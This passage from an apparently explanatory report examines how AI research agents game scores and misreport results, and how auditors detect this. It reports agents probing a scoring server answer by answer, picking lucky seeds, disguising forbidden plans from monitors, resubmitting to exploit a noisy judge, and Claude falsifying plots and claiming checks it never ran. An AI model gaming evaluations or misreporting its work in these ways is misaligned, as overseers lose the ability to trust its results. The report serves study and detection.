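where a is the accuracy of the strong model after the weak one has supervised it, a_weak is the weak model's own accuracy, and a_strong is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

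The agents had no access to the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a score each time. Wen and colleagues describe four ways the agents gamed the evaluation, none of which any researcher had predicted.

| What the agents did | Why it raised the score |
|---|---|
| Looked for shortcuts in the data, such as taking the most common answer to a maths problem as correct | The shortcut often gave the right answer without any supervision by the weak model |
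| Trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next one | The choice favoured models that had been lucky on the test data |
| Changed one prediction at a time and watched the score | Each change revealed a correct answer |
| Ran the computer programs they were supposed to judge | The results showed which programs worked |

The third trick needs only a little arithmetic. If the test has n questions with two possible answers each, changing one prediction moves the accuracy by 1/n, and therefore moves the PGR by

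1 / (n × (a_strong − a_weak)).

If changing an answer raises the score, the new answer is correct, and if it lowers the score, the old one was. The agents used this method on the five questions they were least sure about. With 1,000 questions and a gap of 20 percentage points, correcting five wrong answers would add only 0.025 to the PGR, so this alone could not have raised it from 0.23 to 0.97. An agent that applied the method to every question could get a perfect score without doing any research.

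An agent could describe its training method accurately, give the true score and call the test data "held-out" without revealing that it had tried dozens of seeds on those data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set. They tried patching the environment, but the agents found new tricks. The team concluded that future work should test agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

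Wen and colleagues tested two of the ideas on maths and coding problems. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on maths. The team then tried one of the top ideas, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not adapted the idea well enough, so this is weak evidence that it cannot work at that scale, but it does show that a high score in the original setting did not guarantee a clear improvement in production training.

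### What a log of the agent's reasoning revealed

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger project on the ten alignment failures mentioned earlier, which include deception and sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for small models. For each safety benchmark, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They ranked methods by the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

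They also built in several defences against misleading write-ups. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results. The system froze this text and later attached it to the result, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale once it knew the score. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions. Another rejected papers that did not match their code or left out a detail needed to repeat the run.

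After each run, another monitor checked the agents' full transcripts, including their written reasoning. It split each transcript into chunks and scored each chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a completed cheat). If any chunk scored 4 or more, Opus 4.8 reviewed the whole transcript. This process identified attempted cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%).

In 26 of the 39, the agent ran the same model again in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that repeating the run was rational because it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The frozen paper could not have revealed the repeated runs, because its description of the method was accurate however many times the agent ran it. The transcript showed the repeated runs and that the agent knew any improvement would be luck.

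The other attempts are more worrying because the agents used the write-up itself to mislead a checker. In ten cases, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the monitor. In eight, some of which overlap with the others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan. One agent planned to emphasise in its description that some new constraints were "genuinely generic" and did not mirror the benchmark. Another worked out how to defend a copied pattern by varying its wording. These cases can't be innocent mistakes, but they don't suggest that the agents wanted to undermine safety research, since they were trying to score higher on the assigned task.

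None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported as their best, and only one, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on its score could manipulate evaluations or cherry-pick runs. The figure also does not measure how often reports were misleading. The frozen papers contained no results for the agents to overstate.

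The winning score in such a competition is inflated even when the work is honest, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, by the formula from the worked example. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. To see whether the gains were real, they tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model there for all ten failures.

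### Scores that missed the point of the task

In 2026, another alignment team ran groups of four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours at a time. The agents submitted findings for scoring and competed on a leaderboard. The team's informal account describes a case in which both the leaderboard and the researcher's own impression were too favourable.

In that case, the agents had to teach a model bundles of related concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. To check, the team copied the agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were working on. One agent had decided that the score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries to benefit from the noise. Another was ignoring the practice data and optimising directly against the hidden test. The agents described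 this openly when asked, much as the models in Greenblatt's account did. A single entry would have looked like an ordinary experiment, because the problem was visible only across the series.

The team asked the agents to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and to make it survive further training. The agents' entries reached the maximum score almost immediately, which made the score useless, so the agents designed harder tests and used them to improve their methods. This was their best work, and a second run went much the same way. But their descriptions of the work became so full of private shorthand that the researchers struggled to confirm what the agents had done. Such a write-up may leave readers unable to judge the result even if it contains no false statements.

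In the third case, the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken hold among AI safety researchers. An LLM judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied at random and kept resubmitting the same text to get a high one. Even when asked to do proper research, they kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. Agents in a later run with a different model behaved the same way. One of them started collecting real data after a restart, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place.

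The task may have encouraged this, since it fixed the conclusion in advance and required evidence for only one side. The successive scores would also have looked like progress, and only comparing the drafts would show that the research had stopped.

In all three cases, the score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. Better reporting could have helped them discover this sooner, though it would not have fixed the score. If an agent had written "this score is mostly noise, and my last ten entries were repeats", its supervisor would have had the information she needed to stop the run.

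### A physics paper with adjusted plots

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, found more serious misreporting because he could check the work himself. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about particle collisions. He gave only written instructions and never edited a file. The calculation concerned a quantity describing the shape of the debris from a collision, at a point where the usual approximations fail. He chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself.

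After three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots in which theory and simulation agreed. Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. He later asked for a plot with a band showing three standard sources of uncertainty. Claude left out one source on the grounds that it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Omitting the source is selective reporting, and altering the curve is falsification, for which a human researcher could lose their job.

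Neither change would have been visible in the draft. Schwartz reports that the corrected plot in the final paper looks similar to the doctored one, so even an expert who saw only the first plot would have had little reason to object.

Claude's statements about its own checking were also unreliable. It said it had verified results when it had not, and some of its verification documents contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It often admitted a fault when Schwartz pointed to something specific, but general requests to look for mistakes were less useful. In response to one such request, Claude found no mistakes, although the formula the whole paper depended on was wrong because Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm the error, but Claude corrected it after he told it which part to derive again.

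He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, but in a few cases all three missed the same terms.

The problems don't all have the same explanation. The formula looks like a plain error. Schwartz also noticed that when he pressed Claude for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, which is sycophancy. The adjusted plots are consistent with a habit of making work look successful. Schwartz considers the published paper a valuable contribution to his field, but it took two weeks of correction and some 110 drafts, and it doesn't show the faults he removed from Claude's reporting.

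In an earlier project, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code attempted four machine-learning papers, and three attempts failed. The researchers listed "overexcitement" as a recurring fault because the agents declared success despite obvious failures. In one case, the agents took a measured error of exactly zero as confirmation of their hypothesis, although such a result usually means that the test is broken. The fourth paper reported a negative result, and a 2025 conference for AI-written research accepted it after people had toned down its claims.

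### How companies describe their agents' research

Companies that sell research agents also publish accounts of how well the agents do research, and readers of those accounts face some of the same difficulties. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which said at a launch event in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. The model's 81-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, does not mention this, so outsiders could not use it to find out what Sol had done or how much correction its work had needed.

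Anthropic's two reports are much more open about their agents' failings, but their most important qualifications come late. Wen and colleagues begin by stating that their agents outperform human researchers. They report well into the results that they found no clear improvement in production. Chen and colleagues similarly state at the start that experienced researchers' ideas did worse than the agents' best methods. They explain later that they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic's shorter account of the project does keep two major limitations: the project relied on proxies, and no one checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

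The claim that the agents' methods "largely" preserved the models' general abilities could more easily mislead a reader. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if a model's score on a general benchmark fell by more than chance could plausibly explain. Their appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten main projects, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each drop passed because the check used 200 questions, which is only enough to detect a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. The appendix also states that the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that abilities are unchanged.

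Taken together, the ten drops are stronger evidence than any one of them. If training had no effect, each model would be as likely to gain as to lose, and ten independent losses in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. The comparisons were not independent, however, because the ten projects used only five starting models, and an unusually high baseline score would make every project that shared it look worse. One starting model served three projects, three served two each, and one served a single project. If k trained models are no different from their shared baseline, the chance that the baseline has the highest score of the group is 1/(k + 1). The probability that all ten projects show a loss is then

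1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/216,

or about 0.5%. The training probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions. The report contains the figures needed to work this out, but a reader would have to go to the appendix and consider the ten results together.

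## Checks that use only the paper

Most people who read an agent's paper can't see the files behind it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. It found published code for 83% of them, but random seeds or execution traces, which a reader needs to reproduce a run, for only 38%. Readers of human research have usually had access to even less, so scientists have developed ways to find faults from the published text alone.

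### Recomputing p-values with statcheck

Statcheck is a program that looks for p-values that don't match the statistics beside them. A psychology paper might report "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", where 2.0 measures how far the data depart from no effect and 28 depends on the sample size. Statcheck recalculates the p-value from these two numbers as 0.055, which is not below .05. It still lets the result pass, because the authors may have rounded a value as high as 2.05, which would give a p-value of 0.0498.

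If the mismatch moves a result across the 0.05 threshold, statcheck labels it a gross inconsistency. It can't identify which number is wrong. If an author types "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001" when the statistic was 12.03, statcheck flags the result even though the p-value is correct.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found results it could read in 16,695 of them. About half of those had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Authors may have rounded p-values down on purpose, or checked them less carefully when they liked the result. Journals may also have been more willing to publish papers whose errors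 produced significance.

Many of statcheck's flags are harmless. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck could read 775 of the 1,148 results and flagged 56 of them. Eleven of the 56 were results reported as "p = .000", which is impossible but usually just means a very small number. Another eleven were p-values that the authors had properly raised to allow for multiple tests. The manual checkers had accepted all 22.

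Corrections for multiple tests hardly affected the psychology results, since only 96 of the 30,717 articles mentioned Bonferroni, the best-known correction. They could matter more for AI agents, because three of the four that Gunsilius and colleagues tested nearly always reported a correction with a significant finding. If such an agent printed the corrected p-value next to the original test statistic, statcheck would flag the mismatch, while an agent that ran 300 tests without correcting for them would pass.

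The selective write-up of the deception tests gives p = 0.03 without a test statistic, so statcheck would skip it. The drop of 5.3 points is 1.87 standard deviations, so a fuller write-up would report "Z = 1.87, p = .03". Statcheck assumes that tests are two-sided, so it would recalculate p as 0.06 and flag a gross inconsistency. The flag would disappear if the assistant truthfully added "one-sided". The nineteen missing comparisons and nine missing repeat runs would not affect statcheck's result in either case.

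### Averages that cannot exist

The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, finds averages that no set of whole-number answers could produce. Suppose 25 people rate a model's honesty from 1 to 7, and the paper gives a mean of 4.37. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 109 gives a mean of 4.36 and a total of 110 gives 4.40, so 4.37 is impossible.

The mean of N whole numbers can only move in steps of 1/N. If a paper rounds to D decimal places and N is less than 10ᴰ, the share of possible-looking values that are in fact impossible is

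1 − N / 10ᴰ.

For means reported to two decimal places, the GRIM test would catch about three in four that were wrong at random if the sample had 25 people, and none if it had 100 or more. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who published the test in 2017, found at least one apparently impossible mean in about half of the 71 psychology articles they could check.

GRIM gives a false alarm when the reader uses the wrong N. If six of the 25 people skipped the question, a total of 83 from the other 19 gives a mean of 4.37. If all 25 responded and each person's rating is the average of three questions, a total of 328 across the 75 answers also gives 4.37.

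Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, developed a similar test for machine-learning models that sort items into two groups. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes their software, uses the example of a test set with 100 positive and 1,000 negative items. Suppose a paper reports a sensitivity (the share of positives that the model found) of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.8464. The model must have found 81 positives. It must also have classified 931 of the 1,100 items correctly, because 930 would give an accuracy of 0.8455 and 932 would give 0.8473. It was therefore right about 850 negatives and wrong about 150. These counts fix the F1 score, a common measure that balances missed positives against false alarms:

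F1 = 2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) ≈ 0.4894.

If the paper reports a different F1 score, at least one of its numbers is wrong or the test set was different. An agent that took its F1 score from another run would probably fail this check, but one that took all three scores from the best of ten runs would pass.

Fazekas and Kovács describe an earlier analysis in which they applied the test to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images. Most of the papers ranked methods by scores that were not comparable, although they all used the same images. The test relies on arithmetic and never raises a false alarm by chance. However, it can flag a paper because the reader has misunderstood the experiment, for instance how the researchers averaged their scores.

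### Significant results across many studies

The p-curve is the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2014), in *P-Curve*, proposed using it to judge whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of findings. If there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so as many fall below 0.01 as between 0.04 and 0.05. If there is one, low values are more common. In studies with a 79% chance of detecting an effect, about 18 results fall below 0.01 for each one between 0.04 and 0.05. Researchers who try one analysis after another and stop as soon as p drops below 0.05 produce the opposite pattern, with too many values just under the threshold.

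To test for an excess of low values, Simonsohn and colleagues divide each p-value by 0.05, which gives the chance of a significant result at least that low if there were no effect. They then combine the results:

χ² = −2 Σ ln(pᵢ / 0.05).

Three studies with p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04 give ratios of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8, and a χ² of 14.71. With two degrees of freedom per study, a value at least this high would occur about 2% of the time if there were no true effect. Selective reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole set, although one of the three findings could still be false.

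A single paper seldom reports enough results for the method to be useful. The p-value of 0.03 in the selective write-up has a ratio of 0.6, which is unremarkable. A lone result would need a p-value below 0.0025 to pass the test.

Even with many papers, the p-curve does not show how many studies are missing. Simonsohn and colleagues show in their supplement that discarding whole independent studies leaves the expected shape unchanged. If a hundred teams tested useless methods and published only their significant results, the curve would be flat. A reader could conclude that the papers contained no good evidence, but could not tell how many failures the teams had discarded. If the methods worked, low p-values would be more common than high ones, however many failures were missing. Replication Index's *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) makes the related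 point that the p-curve does not test whether publication bias exists.

Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used software to collect p-values from the text of published papers. They concluded that p-hacking was widespread but that its effect was probably weak compared with the real effects under study. Bishop and Thompson (2016), in *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking*, doubted that the data could support either claim.

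Bishop and Thompson simulated researchers who measure several outcomes and leave out the ones that aren't significant. When the outcomes were unrelated, the p-curve was flat, with no pile-up just below 0.05 that would reveal the omissions. When eight outcomes were strongly correlated, a slight pile-up appeared. But even if every study in a field had no true effect and left out outcomes this way, an analyst would need about 30,000 studies for an 80% chance of detecting the pile-up by comparing p-values just below 0.05 with slightly lower ones.

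They also read 30 of the psychology papers Head and colleagues had used. Many of the p-values had nothing to do with the main hypothesis. For example, one paper on music and verbal learning reported a tiny p-value for the finding that people learned during the task. Results like this make a field's findings look more reliable than they are.

AI agents could mislead the p-curve in another way. Simonsohn and colleagues suspected that people often stop p-hacking once they reach significance, but agents can easily run hundreds of tests, as Sol, Sonnet and Opus did for Gunsilius and colleagues. In 300 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that the smallest p-value falls below 0.01 is

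1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If agents always reported the smallest p-value, the p-curve for a collection of their papers would consist mostly of very low values, and worthless findings would appear well supported. Tests on the same data are correlated, which would weaken this effect. Simonsohn and colleagues revised their method in 2015 to make it more robust to ambitious p-hacking, but few people could run as many analyses as an agent.

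| Fault in the paper | Statcheck | GRIM and the score test | P-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or misattributed number | Catches it if it conflicts with the test statistic beside it | Catch it if the sample size or the other scores rule it out | Can be fooled by it |
| Omitted runs or comparisons | Misses them | Miss them | Can show that many papers together lack good evidence, but not what any one of them left out |
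| P-hacking | Catches only p-values that the author misreported | Miss it | Sometimes detects it across many papers |
| Overclaiming, spin or omitted caveats | Misses them | Miss them | Misses them |

### Why machine-learning papers offer little to check

Machine-learning papers often report no p-values, which leaves a p-curve analyst with nothing to plot. They typically give a table of scores with the best in each column in bold, and perhaps a standard deviation over a few runs. Statcheck usually can't read results in tables, and it needs the reporting style of the American Psychological Association, which Nuijten and colleagues found in few journals outside psychology. Even within psychology, it misses many results. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* cites a validation in which statcheck extracted 57.9% of the results that people had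 found by hand.

GRIM doesn't work on large test sets. If a model classifies 10,000 images, every accuracy with two decimal places is possible. GRIM is more useful for small benchmarks, which are common in safety research. On a test with 200 questions, scores move in steps of half a percentage point, so 71.3% can't be the score of a single run. It could be an average over ten runs, though, and it isn't always clear from the paper which one is reported.

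### Language models as reviewers

A language model can review any paper, whatever statistics it contains. Evidence collected by Ding and colleagues suggests that models are useful for narrow checks but poor at judging whether a paper is believable. One early study found that a model acting as a referee could catch some errors and work through a checklist, but could not reliably judge overall quality. Other research found that LLM reviewers often write shallow criticism and miss serious flaws that human referees notice.

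Several audits also found that LLM reviewers have biases that favour misleading papers. The reviewers gave inflated scores to LLM-written papers, penalised critical statements and disclosures of risk, and rewarded confident overclaiming. Another audit found that their reviews were systematically too generous. Ding and colleagues, who summarise these audits, give the direction of the biases but not their size, so it is hard to know how often the biases would change a decision.

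A reviewer with these biases could prefer the selective write-up of the deception tests to the complete one, which reports that the result disappeared when the tests were repeated. The biases could also affect systems that write papers if developers used the reviewer's scores to train them. According to Ding and colleagues, CycleResearcher, a system that writes papers, learns from an AI reviewer's scores, and The AI Scientist uses an automated reviewer to decide which of its papers to keep. In either case, a preference for confident claims would encourage what Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking.

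Language models also tend to prefer their own writing. Ding and colleagues attribute this to models giving higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes text like their own. Asking several copies of one model to vote does not solve the problem, since they share the preference. A panel of different models helps somewhat. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that a different model can find errors missed by a reviewer that uses the same model as the writer, although the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

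Reviewers that see only the paper can still catch visible faults, but omissions are much harder to detect. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, such reviewers spotted weak measures and overly broad claims, and some of the models that Yun and colleagues tested were good at recognising spin when asked. The judge that Luo and colleagues tested did little better than chance at detecting selective reporting when it had no logs or code.

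### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if misleading papers are rare. Suppose a check catches 80% of misleading papers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of sound ones (its specificity). If a share π of all papers are misleading, the share of flagged papers that really are misleading is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)).

| Misleading papers among 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Sound papers flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are correct |
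|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

If agents resemble medical researchers, who put spin in more than half of their abstracts about failed experiments, a flag for spin in an agent's write-up of a failed experiment is likely to be correct. A flag for fabrication is much weaker evidence, because fabrication seems to be rare among both humans and the better agents. If only 1% of papers contained fabrication, a check that caught 80% of them could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 of the other papers for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

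A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it is as accurate as the first and 1% of papers are misleading, about 39% of the papers that both checks flag would be misleading. Two LLM judges with the same biases would do worse, because if one flagged a sound paper by mistake, the other probably would too.

Correctly flagging a paper as misleading gives little evidence of intent. Suppose that 10% of papers are misleading, that one in twenty of those is deliberately so, and that the check catches deliberate and accidental cases equally often. About 47% of flagged papers will be misleading, but only 2.4% will be deliberately misleading. The deliberate share of misleading papers is one in twenty both before and after the check, so a flag doesn't help distinguish deliberate cases from accidental ones.

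These checks may catch careless authors more often than dishonest ones. They would flag an agent that mistyped a test statistic, but an agent that wanted to deceive could run statcheck on its own draft, make sure its averages were possible, and report a real result from its luckiest run. A supervisor who sees a flag should therefore ask for the calculation and the files behind the number before deciding why it is wrong.

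## Checks against run records and prior plans

The files behind a reported number show where it came from. To judge whether the author picked it out of many, a reader also needs to know what the author had planned to report. Researchers can show this through preregistration, which means recording their hypotheses and planned analyses, with a date, before they know the results. Medical researchers have used public registries this way for more than two decades, so there is some evidence on how much it helps.

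### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers usually publish these whatever the result, which limits the distortion from unpublished studies.

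Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had an entry in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and all of the later ones did.

A registry entry names the primary outcome, so researchers can't measure several things and then present the most successful one as their target. Twelve of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the target afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether the twelve included the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That would have been close to the old rate.

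Other things besides registration changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a switch to tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They could not rule out that routine care had improved, which would leave a new treatment less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials. Because registration reached every trial in the sample at about the same time, the data can't separate its effect from those of other changes.

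The trials' dates are another reason for caution. Twelve of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so their researchers registered them after the work had begun, though before publication. Late registration can still stop researchers from switching outcomes at the very end, but it is a weaker check than a plan written before the first patient enrolled.

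### Plans that journals accept in advance

Some journals offer a stricter arrangement called a registered report. Before the results are known, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

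The 96% is hard to believe as a record of everything psychologists tried. If a share h of hypotheses are true, and studies detect a true effect with probability w, the share of significant results at the 5% level is

h × w + (1 − h) × 0.05.

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need a 96% chance of detecting the effect to reach 96%. The 44% could arise under more ordinary conditions, for example if half of the hypotheses were true and studies detected 83% of the true effects.

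Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, which would lower the success rate without any change in honesty. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible but unproven explanation for the gap.

Preregistration has a weaker record when the journal hasn't committed to publishing the study whatever its results. Another comparison paired 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, and left out registered reports. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. This gives no sign that preregistration reduces positive results when authors and journals can still decide what to publish after seeing the results. The percentages can't be compared with those of Scheel and colleagues, who counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, because this comparison counted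 many results per paper.

### Outcomes that changed anyway

A plan also does little good unless someone compares it with the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or failing that a registry entry, and searched the paper for every planned outcome. They accepted any change the authors had declared, since there are often good reasons to change an outcome.

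The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also reported 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Fifty-eight trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. This is a strict standard, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes favoured the treatment.

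Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked space to report all planned outcomes, although the papers they published included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

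### Plans and run counts for an agent

An agent's supervisor could automate much of that comparison, because software can log the plan, every run and every draft. Ding and colleagues note that the "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated yeast genetics experiments two decades ago, already recorded its hypotheses and the origin of its results in machine-readable form.

The date on a plan is weaker evidence that the plan came before the results when the plan is an agent's than when it is for a medical trial. A trial takes years, so a plan registered before the first patient enrolls can't be based on the results. An agent can finish an experiment in an hour, write the plan afterwards and then run the experiment again. The date is therefore of little use unless the supervisor also has a log of everything the agent ran before that date, stored where the agent can't edit it.

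In the worked example about deception tests, the selective write-up reported only one of 20 comparisons and one of 10 repeat runs. The table shows what four checks would reveal about it.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with a dated plan | A plan that the agent can't alter later | The plan lists 20 comparisons, and the report gives one |
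| Count all the runs | A log from the system that starts the runs | The agent repeated the test ten times with the method and reported one repeat |
| Match each number to its source | The result files | Nothing, because all four deception rates come from the runs described |
| Repeat the main result | New runs that the agent does not select | The improvement will probably disappear |

The number of comparisons is useful even if the auditor never opens the other result files. With 20 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. The reported p-value of 0.03 is well above that, so the result is not significant after correction. An auditor who doubts the log can check the bill for computing time. If the report describes two runs and the bill would cover thirty, the auditor should ask what the rest of the computing time was used for.

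Repeating the result costs more but depends less on the agent's records. Suppose the auditor trains the largest model four more times with the method and four more times without it. With a standard deviation of 2 points per run, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

2 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 1.4 points.

A drop of 2.3 points or more would then be significant at the 5% level. A method that really cut deception by 5.3 points would pass this test about 98% of the time, and one with no effect would pass 5% of the time. The auditor has to fix the number of runs in advance and use all eight, or the repeat will have the same fault as the original.

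*EviBound* (2025) gives an extreme example of claims without evidence. Its agent claimed success on eight tasks, and verification confirmed none of them until the system imposed checks on what the agent could claim. With so few tasks, up to 31% of such claims could still be sound, but the result shows that an agent's statement that it has completed a task can be very weak evidence that it has.

### Tracing a number to its source

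The matching check has had the most thorough test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran it on papers and files from Lee and colleagues' benchmark and compared its results with their own hand labels for 256 numbers.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
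| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a threshold, or an extraction error | 45 |

That leaves 53 unsupported numbers, of which 47 (89%) had the wrong source. Weighting to correct for how the team drew the sample lowers the share to 81%, the "four in five" given earlier. Typical cases were a standard deviation reported as an average, one run's result reported as the mean of several, and a baseline's score credited to the new method.

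Two members of the team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 94% of them. The labels are less reliable than this suggests. The first annotator had revised four labels after a consistency review with an AI assistant, and gave the same label to only 75% of 20 earlier numbers when relabelling them blind. Every change was towards "wrong source", so some of the numbers labelled traceable may not be.

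Automatically searching the agent's files for a reported value is a poor check, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. In the labelled samples, this search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also uses the words around a number. It applies fixed rules and doesn't use a language model.

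The checker first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percentage sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It stores each number with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then indexes the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with their labels. The index excludes code, notes and the paper itself, since an agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment took place.

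For each number in the paper, the checker finds the file entries that round to the same value. It sets aside entries from bulk data, such as long lists of raw measurements, and scores the rest by how many words they share with the paper. If C is the set of content words around the number in the paper and E is the set attached to the file entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where the vertical bars mean the number of words in a set. Suppose the sentence about a 26.2% deception rate has nine content words. A file entry labelled "negotiation, largest, method, deception, rate" shares all five of its words with the sentence and scores 5 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.56. A timer reading of 26.2 labelled "negotiation, elapsed, seconds" shares one word and scores 1 / (√11 × 3) ≈ 0.10. The checker requires at least 0.12.

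A high score could still be a coincidence if the files contain many similar numbers with similar labels. To guard against this, the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different values placed in the same sentence. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

and certifies the number only if p is 0.1 or less. In practice, the real value must beat all ten decoys. The entropy of 0.8749 from the first example of tracing passed with a score of 0.38. The value of 0.1000 that matched 24 entries failed, because the best of them scored only 0.11.

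### How far to trust a certificate

Of the 85 labelled numbers the checker certified, the annotators had judged 78 traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the thresholds before labelling anything. In papers they set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The word score and the decoy test protect against different errors. Adding the word score to the value search raised precision from 77% to 92%. The decoy test did not raise precision further, but it made the checker accept far fewer numbers that were certainly wrong. When the team tried an extra decoy that the checker had not used, the word score alone accepted it 18.9% of the time and the full checker 1.3% of the time.

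Precision also depends on how many of the numbers are sound to begin with. In the papers set aside for testing, about 69% were traceable. The checker certified 34% of those, and its weighted precision of 95% implies that it certified about 4% of the unsupported ones. If a share π of an agent's numbers are traceable, the precision is therefore roughly

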